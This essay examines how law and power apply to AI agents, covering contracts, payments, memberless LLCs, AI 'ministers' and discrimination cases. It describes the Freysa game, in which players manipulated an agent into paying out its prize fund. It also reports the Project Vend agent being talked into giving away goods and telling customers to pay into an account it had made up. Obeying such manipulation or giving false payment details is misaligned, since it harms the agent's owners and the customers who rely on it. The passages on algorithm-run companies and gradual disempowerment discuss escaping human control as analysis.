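In the United States, the main rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Contract law normally requires both sides to intend a deal. According to the Act's official comments, that intention comes from people's decision to program and use the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments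 treat the acts of a person's software as the person's own.

In 1999, the commissioners were thinking of systems such as a carmaker's computer that reorders parts when its data meets preset conditions. But they foresaw that AI might produce programs that learn from experience and devise their own instructions, and they expected courts to interpret "electronic agent" to include such programs. The definition therefore probably covers today's agents.

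The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), has published similar rules in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which dates from July 2024 and has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who an automated action is attributed to. If they have not agreed, it is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

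Identifying that person can be difficult when an agent runs on another company's servers. The official guide to the Model Law suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If a café owner uses Claude to buy coffee, the buyer would therefore normally be the café owner, not Anthropic.

The guide describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality". Article 5 avoids the word "decision" in case it implied that they had either. This determines who is bound by the contract, but not who chose its terms. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user has formal authority over a purchase even when the agent has real authority.

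### One order of coffee

Suppose Rosa owns a café. She tells an AI agent to keep coffee beans in stock and to spend no more than $400 on any order. One night, the agent finds that the café is low on beans.

| Step | What happens | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rosa sets the task and the limit | No contract yet, but her intention to buy comes from this step |
| Order | The agent compares suppliers and orders 20 kg from a roaster for $360 | Rosa makes an offer |
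| Arrival | The order enters the roaster's computer system | The roaster has received it, even if no employee has seen it |
| Confirmation | The roaster's software checks its stock and confirms | The roaster accepts, and the contract binds both sides |
| Payment | The agent charges Rosa's card | Rosa pays her debt |

Rosa owes the $360 even if she slept through the exchange. If the payment fails, the roaster can sue her but not the agent. The agent had no legal power of its own, like the child who posts Ben's letter. But the agent chose the supplier and the quantity, whereas the child did not choose the field or negotiate the price.

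Now suppose the agent misreads a figure and orders 200 kg for $3,600. The roaster does not know about Rosa's $400 limit. Under the Model Law, the order is still hers, because Article 7 does not allow her to disown an action merely because it was unexpected.

Article 8 of the Model Law may help Rosa. It prevents the other side from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If Rosa has bought 20 kg a month from the same roaster for a year, the roaster would struggle to hold her to an order for 200 kg. A roaster that had never dealt with her might have no reason to suspect a mistake.

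The American Act is less helpful. If Rosa had typed 200 into the roaster's website herself, and the site had given her no chance to correct the error, she could cancel the order. She would have to report the mistake promptly, send back any coffee and not have benefited from it. But this right covers only errors that individuals make, so Rosa lost it by delegating the purchase. Her software's error falls under the general law of mistake, which is less certain to release her.

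The law of mistake often depends on what the other side knew, a test that is hard to apply when the other side is also a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold ether, a digital currency, for about 250 times its market price. Nobody was watching the trades, though anyone who had been would have realised that something had gone wrong. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

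Most of the judges asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not expected to profit from somebody's mistake, so they held that the contracts were valid. One judge dissented, arguing that the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the prices. That test seems better suited to AI agents. The programmer in this case had written the rule that set the price, but an agent can arrive at a price that nobody wrote into it.

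### Spending without owning

Payment companies mostly give agents access to an account that belongs to someone else. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of their users' cards. A token is a substitute card number that can be restricted, for example to one shop or a maximum amount. The user still owes the bill. If the agent misbehaves, the bank can easily revoke its power to spend by cancelling the token, without replacing the card.

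A spending limit offers only partial protection. If Rosa's bank refuses the $3,600 payment, she may still owe the roaster the money, because the limit blocks the payment but doesn't cancel the contract. A limit of $400 per order also wouldn't stop an agent from placing ten unnecessary orders of $300.

Tokens also give power to the companies that issue them. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) argues that, once agents make purchases, control of the transaction matters more than control of the interface. A card network could keep an agent out of much of online shopping, however good the agent is, by refusing to issue it tokens.

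The networks are also preparing for purchases with no human shopper. In June 2026, Mastercard launched a service that lets agents transact with one another (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). In November, Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents (PYMNTS, *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026). These launches show what the companies expect, but they are weak evidence of what customers want. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) found that many shoppers were still wary of letting a bot make the final decision.

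Cryptocurrency allows a stronger form of control. Anyone or anything with a crypto wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in the wallet, because the network checks the key and not the user's identity or legal status. A developer can have software generate its own key inside secure hardware designed so that no human can read the key. The software can then spend money that its human owner cannot.

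The software still does not own the money, which in law presumably belongs to whoever supplied it or deployed the software. But a court order to return the money is of little use if nobody can obtain the key needed to move it. The issuers of certain dollar-backed tokens can still freeze them, and a hosting company can switch off the computer that runs the software. Neither is as simple as cancelling a card, and both require knowing which tokens or which computer to target.

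One risk of letting software control a wallet is that anyone who can manipulate the software can control the wallet too. A public game in November 2024 showed this. The developers of an AI agent called Freysa put it in charge of a prize fund and told it never to release the money. Players paid a fee for each message they sent to try to change its decision. After 481 failed attempts, one player got the agent to treat its function for approving payments as one for receiving them, and it paid out about $47,000. The developers had designed the game to allow this, so nobody lost money unwillingly.

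### A shop run by Claude

*Project Vend* (Anthropic and Andon Labs, 2025) describes how a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves when Claudius asked them to.

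Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but its business lost money, going from about $1,000 to less than $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes as a novelty and sold them for less than it had paid. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount codes and free items. For a while, it told them to send payments to an account it had made up.

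The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models ran the shop with better tools for tracking costs and customers, and the business expanded to New York and London. It rarely had a week in which it lost money. But the agent was still easy to mislead. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5.

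Customers in both places enjoyed testing the agent, so ordinary shoppers might have caused smaller losses. The models also date from 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. The experiment is more useful as an example of control without ownership. Claudius made nearly all the commercial decisions, but it owned nothing, so the companies behind it bore the losses. Some of its power also passed to customers, who got lower prices by arguing with it.

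### A company with no human members

Claudius worked for companies that humans controlled. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an algorithm could control a company that had no human owners. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a common form of American business. An LLC is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court. Its owners, called members, have wide freedom to decide how it operates, and they set out the rules in an operating agreement.

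Suppose Rosa forms an LLC with herself as the only member and gives it $50,000. She signs an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular program determines, and then she resigns. If the company can continue without members, the program controls a legal person that no human owns.

The program would still not be a person. The LLC it directed could even own the program and the computer it ran on. But in practice, the program could use many of the incidents in Kurki's bundle through the company.

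*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) supports the basic argument on the ground that the requirements for forming an LLC do not explicitly demand human agency. The legal difficulty arises after Rosa resigns, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override this rule in some states, or that two LLCs could avoid it by owning each other. The legal scholar Matthew Scherer replied that courts would be unlikely to accept such a reading, because legislatures never meant to create companies without people.

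Scherer's objection is persuasive. Judges do not have to read a statute in the way that best suits a clever scheme, and nobody would have an obvious right to defend in court a company that has no members. But Scherer is predicting what judges would do, and judges in some states may decide differently.

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the secretary of state of Delaware, where many American companies are registered. In GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, she said that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. That wouldn't block Bayern's scheme, in which a human starts the company and then leaves. Nor would tax offices and banks that ask a new company to name a responsible individual. Rosa could give her own name, and it might be years before anyone noticed that she had left.

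Others object that such companies would be dangerous even if they were legal. According to Brensing, Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, argues that they would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes, and would weaken democratic control. Brensing thinks that laws requiring companies to disclose their real owners have partly dealt with this. That is less true in the United States, where the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country from its main disclosure rule in March 2025.

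Brensing, who favours limited legal personhood for AI, proposes a safer version in which an AI system runs an operating company, but a holding company under human control owns that company and can close it down. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is in development. The design avoids the problem of a company with no members only because humans keep the ultimate power. Legally, it looks much like an ordinary subsidiary whose owners let software manage it.

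### The Roman peculium

A similar problem arose in Roman law with enslaved people, who did much of the trading in Roman cities but could not own property. A master could give an enslaved person a fund called a *peculium* to manage and trade with, but the master remained its legal owner and could take it back.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency* that when an enslaved trader failed to pay a debt, the creditor could recover all of it from the master if the master had ordered the deal. If the deal arose from the trader's management of the peculium, a fund in his charge, the master was liable only up to the value of that fund. For example, suppose a trader with a peculium of 1,000 coins owed a wine merchant 1,500. If the master had ordered the purchase, the merchant could claim the full 1,500 from him, but otherwise no more than 1,000.

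Some legal scholars have suggested the peculium as a model for AI agents because it would let a user give an agent a fixed sum to trade with freely, without risking everything else she owns. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) discusses versions by Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo, who called the peculium a "proto-limited liability company".

This would change current law. If Rosa gives her agent a prepaid card with $1,000 on it and the agent makes a valid contract for $1,500 of coffee, she owes the full $1,500. With a modern peculium, she would owe only $1,000, and the roaster would lose the other $500. Sellers would need to check how much an agent's fund contained and whether other sellers already had claims on it. That would be difficult if a thousand copies of the agent were spending from one fund at once.

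The comparison also fails in more basic ways. Enslaved Roman traders were human beings whom the law wrongly treated as property, and freeing them recognised the persons they already were. It is unknown whether an AI system is anyone the law could recognise. Many enslaved people also hoped to buy their freedom with what they earned through the peculium, which gave them a strong reason to trade carefully. The law gives an AI agent no comparable reason, and the agent may trade carefully only because of how its developer trained it.

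Chesterman warns that equating AI with oppressed humans risks trivialising the achievement of human rights, and doubts that discarded slave law is a good argument for anything. He also considers borrowing from slave law unnecessary, because electronic agents already make contracts without being persons and anyone who wants to limit their losses can form a company. If Rosa's agent traded for a company with $1,000 of capital, she would get much the same protection as a Roman master. Existing safeguards would also apply, such as a court's power to hold the company's owners liable if they had used it for fraud.

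A company can do most of what a peculium would do. A peculium would save everyone with a shopping agent from having to register a company, but sellers would bear losses that now fall on the people who chose to use the agents.

### A minister and a board member

Two governments have given AI systems official titles. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Albania's information society agency first built Diella as a chatbot, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama said Diella would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them from corruption.

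Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the Albanian state's decisions. The legal answer is fairly clear for Diella, the virtual minister. Diella has a minister's title, but the president's decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and operating Diella. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional.

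Diella's role in practice is less clear. It has helped citizens obtain official documents online, but it is uncertain whether it has ever chosen the winner of a tender. A system that only checked bids for missing papers would have much less power than one that picked the winner, but either could hold Diella's title.

Diella's first year also cast doubt on the claim that software would remove corruption. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (September 2026) reported that prosecutors were investigating the agency that developed Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The investigation does not prove Sula's claim, and the allegations against the agency do not show that anyone tampered with Diella. But the people who build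 and maintain a system that judges bids are well placed to influence the results, so replacing officials with software moves the opportunity for corruption to them.

Rama has not abandoned the project. On 25 September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to *Rama* (2026), a report by the Kosovo news outlet Zëri.

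In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which owns much of the country's state industry, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board of directors as a voting member. The fund said it had trained the system on its internal rules and on board decisions going back to 2008.

Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors, so SKAI's vote probably has no legal force of its own unless the fund's own statute makes an exception. SKAI also has no assets to compensate the fund for a bad decision. Responsibility therefore stays with the human directors and the fund. Similarly, in 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, said it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board, but local law did not recognise VITAL as a director and it was in effect an observer.

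The fund's announcement did not identify any decision that SKAI had changed, and the system's role by late 2026 is unclear. Even a valid vote would give it little power by Dahl's test. On a board of nine, one vote changes the result only when the other eight are evenly split, or nearly so. Even without a board seat, SKAI could have much more influence by briefing the directors before they vote, especially if they had no time to read the papers themselves.

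## Does the power belong to the AI or to the people behind it?

Software that settles insurance claims can decide thousands of cases a week without an official title, while Diella and SKAI may decide very little despite theirs. People disagree about whether the software's power belongs to the company using it, the software itself, or an arrangement that nobody controls.

An imaginary case makes these answers easier to compare. A home insurer covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. It buys a claims system that a software vendor trained on past claims from several insurers. The system reads the claim form, the photographs and the plumber's report, and scores each claim from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that the leak was slow. The insurer refuses any claim that scores 70 or more, once a claims handler has signed the refusal.

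Omar claims £4,000 for damage from a burst pipe. The system gives his claim a score of 74, and the handler, who has 20 refusals to sign that day on top of her other work, signs his refusal after a glance. She would have paid him if she had read the file. Nobody involved knows that the system gives higher scores to claims with dark photographs, which it does because dark photographs in the training data often showed old stains. Omar's photographs were dark because he took them in the cupboard under the stairs.

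### The company that uses it

On the instrumental view, an AI system is a tool, and the power exercised through it belongs to whoever uses it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defended a version of this in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argued that people own robots and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how the robots learn, so it is a mistake to describe robots as persons or hold them responsible for what they do.

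The insurer has power over Omar by Dahl's test because it chose the cutoff of 70. If it had chosen 75, he would have his money. The vendor also has power over him, because it chose the training data and could have corrected the fault with dark photographs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give both developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents.

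Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They expect capability to keep growing, but think people can stop power from growing with it. A model that assesses insurance claims very accurately, for example, has no power over anybody until an insurer connects it to payments.

They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns when a system crosses a safety limit, and restricting each system to the access its task requires. If a person had to approve every decision, they expect that the person would end up approving without checking, or that the system would lose out to less safe competitors. The insurer could let its system approve claims but not refuse them, or have someone re-examine a random sample of refusals each month. Those monthly checks might well have uncovered the problem with dark photographs.

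Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They accept that market forces did not work this way in social media, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular algorithm.

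Insurance claims seem closer to social media. A car crash is public and expensive for the company, but a wrongly refused claim saves the insurer £4,000 unless Omar challenges it. He does not know that his photographs were the problem, so the insurer can control the system but has little financial reason to look for this fault. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation should fill such gaps.

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury is more concerned about how companies avoid responsibility by describing software as though it were human, which she named "moral outsourcing" in 2018. Her essay for MIT Technology Review, *Debates over AI consciousness are a trap* (2026), applies the idea to reports of AI agents "going rogue". She argues that the harm comes from companies that rushed their products to market, and that everything an AI system does traces back, directly or indirectly, to the organisations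 that built it.

Companies sometimes shift blame onto their software. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes what happened after xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025. The company attributed the posts to a code update independent of the model, and an apology appeared under Grok's name. But in 2026, when claiming authorship was useful, the company told a federal court in Colorado that every choice in building Grok is an expressive act, which would bring those choices under the constitutional protection of free speech.

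Chowdhury's criticism would apply to the insurer if it told Omar that "the system" had refused his claim. The company bought the system, connected it to payments and set the cutoff. But her argument is mainly about who should answer for the harm, and that person or company may not have determined the result. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if she was asleep when it happened. Similarly, the insurer should answer for the refusal of Omar's claim, although nobody there decided that a dark photograph should cost him £4,000.

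### The system itself

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that earlier technologies mainly amplified the power of people and organisations that already had it, as the printing press amplified speech, but that some AI systems now exercise power in their own right. They think that treating AI as a tool hides this change, so they count these systems as a fourth actor in society. Enterprises, one of the other three, have no minds either, but it makes sense to treat them as actors because of their position in society and their effects on it.

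They divide power into five kinds: economic, epistemic (roughly, power over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. The claims system has economic power because its score determines who gets paid. It has epistemic power inside the company if staff accept the score as the true account of what happened to Omar's pipe, and authoritative power if they treat the score as a ruling. It has little or no narrative or physical power.

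Looking at the system as an actor draws attention to effects that no single company would notice. Suppose eight insurers use it, and each wrongly refuses 500 claims a year because the photographs were too dark. Each insurer has 500 scattered errors that look like bad luck, but 4,000 households have lost money for the same reason.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object that existing law often misses this kind of harm. Data-protection law, for example, concentrates on violations of individual rights, so Omar could win a complaint without anyone fixing the fault. The EU's AI Act focuses on particular uses of a system, which come after its developers have made the important design choices.

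These are good reasons to inspect the vendor, but a regulator could do that without calling its software an actor. The comparison with enterprises is also weaker than it looks. A company's managers usually want it to survive, and they can hire lawyers, lobby ministers and buy rivals to protect its position. The claims system can do nothing to protect its own position, so if the insurer considers dropping it, the vendor's sales staff will try to change the insurer's mind.

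Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues deny that these systems are persons, and they also criticise company law for letting firms use AI on a large scale without making clear who is responsible. Their purpose is therefore the opposite of moral outsourcing. Even so, an insurer's lawyers might find it convenient to quote an article that describes the claims system as a centre of power.

The philosopher Seth Lazar explains a system's large effects without attributing power to the system itself. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that computational systems, especially those using AI, let fewer people have bigger effects on a wider range of choices in more people's lives. Some of these effects are direct, such as a refused claim. Others change the options people have or steer their choices, as when a website's design leads visitors to share more data than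 they intended.

Before the eight insurers bought the system, they might have employed 800 claims handlers between them, each with power over only her own files. Now perhaps a dozen engineers at the vendor affect every claimant at all eight companies. Much of the handlers' power has gone to these engineers and the managers who direct them.

This seems to be the best description of the insurance case, with one qualification. The engineers greatly affect claimants but only partly control that effect, because they do not know about the dark photographs. Several other parties could also have changed Omar's result.

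| Who or what | What they control | What would have got Omar his money |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's managers | The purchase, the cutoff and the number of staff | A cutoff of 75 |
| The vendor's engineers | The training data and the design | More dark photographs of sudden leaks in the training data |
| The claims handler | The signature on each refusal | Enough time to read the file |
| The claims system | The score | A score below 70 |
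| Omar | His evidence and whether he complains | Better-lit photographs |

Dahl's measure does not divide power into shares that add up to 100%. Any of these changes would have changed the outcome, so there may be no single answer to who "really" refused the claim. A more useful question is who could have known about the fault and had the authority to fix it, which points to the vendor and the insurer.

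### An arrangement that nobody steers

Even people with the authority to fix a fault may not be free to do so. Suppose the insurer's managers learn that their system refuses too many valid claims. In a typical year, ten of every hundred customers claim an average of £2,000 each, so paying every claim would cost £200 per policy. The system refuses one claim in ten, which cuts the cost to £180. The managers want to raise the cutoff so that the system refuses only one in twenty, at a cost of £190.

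Their competitors use the same system and still pay out £180. Customers comparing policies can see a £10 difference in price but not the difference in refusal rates, so the first insurer to become more generous loses business. Managers at every company therefore leave the cutoff alone, even though all of them might prefer a fairer system.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that pressures like this could cause humanity to lose its influence over society without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies and states serve people reasonably well today, the paper argues, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It suggests that institutions' dependence on people may matter even more. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

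If AI systems did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to treat people well. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income. Such a state depends less on taxing its citizens and can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages might become similarly unresponsive to its citizens.

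Citizens could keep the same formal rights. People would still vote and politicians would still pass laws, but the politicians might rely on AI systems to recommend and draft those laws and to explain existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people might be richer than they are today but have less say. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford basic necessities as AI systems outcompeted them for land, energy and raw materials.

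Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures spread from one institution to another, so institutions are less able to correct each other. For example, voters might demand laws to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, which makes those laws harder to pass.

The claims handlers illustrate part of this argument on a small scale. When 100 people read the insurer's claims, managers who wanted to refuse more of them needed the handlers' cooperation. Some handlers might have quietly paid valid claims anyway, and one might have gone to a journalist. Managers can now lower a cutoff without that cooperation. Omar still has the same contract and right to complain, but the company depends less on employees who might have taken his side. It still depends on its customers' premiums, so the larger argument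 about people becoming economically unnecessary does not apply here.

### Would people let it happen?

Critics of gradual disempowerment argue that it underestimates people's ability to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this scenario feedback only reinforces the danger, so society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, organise against it and sometimes change its course. Jedlička does not expect this to go smoothly, and thinks that anticipating very advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

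Recent cases give each side some support. Opposition helped to end Robodebt, though only after more than four years, and has not yet stopped the WISeR pilot. As Jedlička would expect, automation did not stop people from objecting. But both cases arose in societies that still depend heavily on human work, so they cannot show how effective opposition would be without that dependence.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, answers that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That answer is not enough by itself, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to continue but doubt how much it would achieve.

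Votes can protect people whose labour the economy does not need. Most pensioners do little paid work and few serve as soldiers or officials, yet many democracies treat them fairly generously, partly because they vote in large numbers. The example has limits, since pensioners' children still work and today's workers expect to become pensioners themselves. No country has yet had an economy that needs hardly anyone's labour, so nobody knows what would happen in one.

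People can lose influence even if they never had full control. Some might object that people never had the control they are supposedly losing, and they would be right that humanity is not firmly in charge. Even if most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to close a data centre, they could not count on getting their way, because courts and property law protect the company.

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before competing directly against autonomous AI agents. If they are right, power would first move from some people to others, as Lazar describes, and only later, if at all, away from people in general.

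### The off switch

People often delegate decisions without becoming powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they normally keep ways to change the objectives, rules and authority they have handed over. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over such arrangements and have no realistic way to restore it. Whether power still belongs to the people behind an AI system therefore depends largely on how easily they can withdraw the system's power.

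OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a useful safeguard, but somebody has to give the order first, and no one would give it over the dark photographs because no one knows about them.

An AI company that halts a job mostly loses time and computing power, whereas an insurer that switches off its claims system still has claims to settle. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive every working day, and the insurer has kept only five of its 100 handlers, who each settle ten a day. On the first day without the system, they settle 50 claims and leave 950. If the insurer can recruit and train ten more handlers each month, the staff will take ten months to keep up with new claims. By then, about 100,000 will be waiting, or five months' worth.

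The insurer could instead pay every claim automatically until it had enough staff, much as Innovaccer planned to do with requests in Ohio. That would protect honest claimants. But the system normally refuses about 100 claims a day. At £2,000 each, paying them would cost an extra £200,000 a day, even if news of the policy did not attract more dishonest claims.

Managers facing these costs might keep a system they know makes mistakes. Their dependence also strengthens the vendor, which can raise its price or delay repairs.

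The British Post Office's use of Horizon, an ordinary accounting system, shows how long such dependence can last. Horizon recorded shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches for theft or false accounting. In 2019, a High Court judge found that faults in the software could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office was still using a later, more reliable version in 2025 because the replacement for Horizon was not ready.

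An organisation can plan ahead so that withdrawing an AI system remains practical. The insurer could have people settle a tenth of its claims without the system, which would take ten handlers. Those handlers could train others in an emergency, and comparing their decisions with the system's might also reveal faults. Employing them would reduce the savings from the system, so a company under pressure from cheaper competitors may not do it unless a regulator requires every company to.

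Even a quick and cheap off switch would not settle who has power while the system is running. A football club can sack its manager at any time, but until it does, the manager picks the team. Likewise, the insurer can use the switch to stop the system from scoring claims, but not to change how it scores Omar's.

The possibility of dismissal gives the club some influence over a manager who wants to keep the job. It does not influence the claims model, which will score dark photographs the same way whether or not the insurer is thinking of dropping it. It may influence the vendor, who could lose the contract, but only over faults the insurer is likely to discover.

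A defender of the instrumental view could reply that someone can have power without using it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. By similar reasoning, the insurer has power over its claims system even when it doesn't intervene.

That is true, and it is a good reason to hold the insurer responsible. But the insurer's power over the system gives it control over Omar's result only if it knows something is wrong. To find out, it would need somebody to read a sample of refused files properly, which is the work it bought the system to avoid.

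## How does the law reach decisions that no person made?

Omar, whose dark photographs cost him £4,000, had paid for cover against burst pipes, so he could sue the insurer for breach of contract, whoever or whatever refused his claim. He would not have to prove that the claims system had power of its own. Many legal rules similarly attach a consequence to an outcome and make a particular person or company answer for it. Since 2023, courts and legislatures have applied such rules to software in lending, hiring, customer service and driving.

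### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When a bank refuses a loan because of a low credit score, both the bank and the agency that calculated the score could argue that the article doesn't apply to them. The bank can truthfully say that it doesn't know how the score came about, and the agency can say that it didn't refuse anyone a loan.

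The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's top court, addressed this question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman, identified as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to remove entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

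The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have had one.

Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give her side and contest the result.

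Much like Dahl's test, the holding depends on how far the score changes what lenders do, and this is also its main limit. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of lenders' behaviour. A bank that weighs the score against payslips and an interview might fall outside the ruling, and the court did not specify how much reliance is too much. It also left open whether SCHUFA had acted unlawfully. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the German court to decide whether a national law authorised the scoring.

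In February 2025, the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

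In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new wording would have let an automated decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would have made one of the article's exceptions much easier to use, since a lender with plenty of staff might struggle to show necessity under the present text.

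National governments seem to have rejected the proposal. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that the governments' first compromise text had dropped it. The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists changes on cookies, AI training and the reporting of security incidents, but none to Article 22. Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still stand, but the proposal could return because the European Parliament must still adopt its own position before the two sides negotiate.

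### Who rejected the applicant?

Employers also buy assessments that they can't fully inspect. Workday, a Californian company, sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 and, by his account, got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

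American anti-discrimination statutes apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a task they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses staff or software to do it. On this theory, Workday is the agent, so the software needs no legal status.

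To test Workday's argument, the judge imagined a vendor that sells employers a tool knowing that it screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know the tool does this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. As in SCHUFA, one company has formal authority over the outcome and another knows how it is produced.

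The order relied on Mobley's allegation that the software does more than mechanically apply employers' criteria, so a vendor of a simple filter might escape liability. The judge had to assume at that stage that his factual allegations were true. She also rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

The surviving federal claims concern disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025, the judge provisionally let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that the same evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations.

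Workday has since argued that the federal age-discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country agree, but Lin rejected the argument, according to HR Dive. In June 2026, she also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this law would make Workday directly liable for its own part in any discrimination, whether or not its customers were liable.

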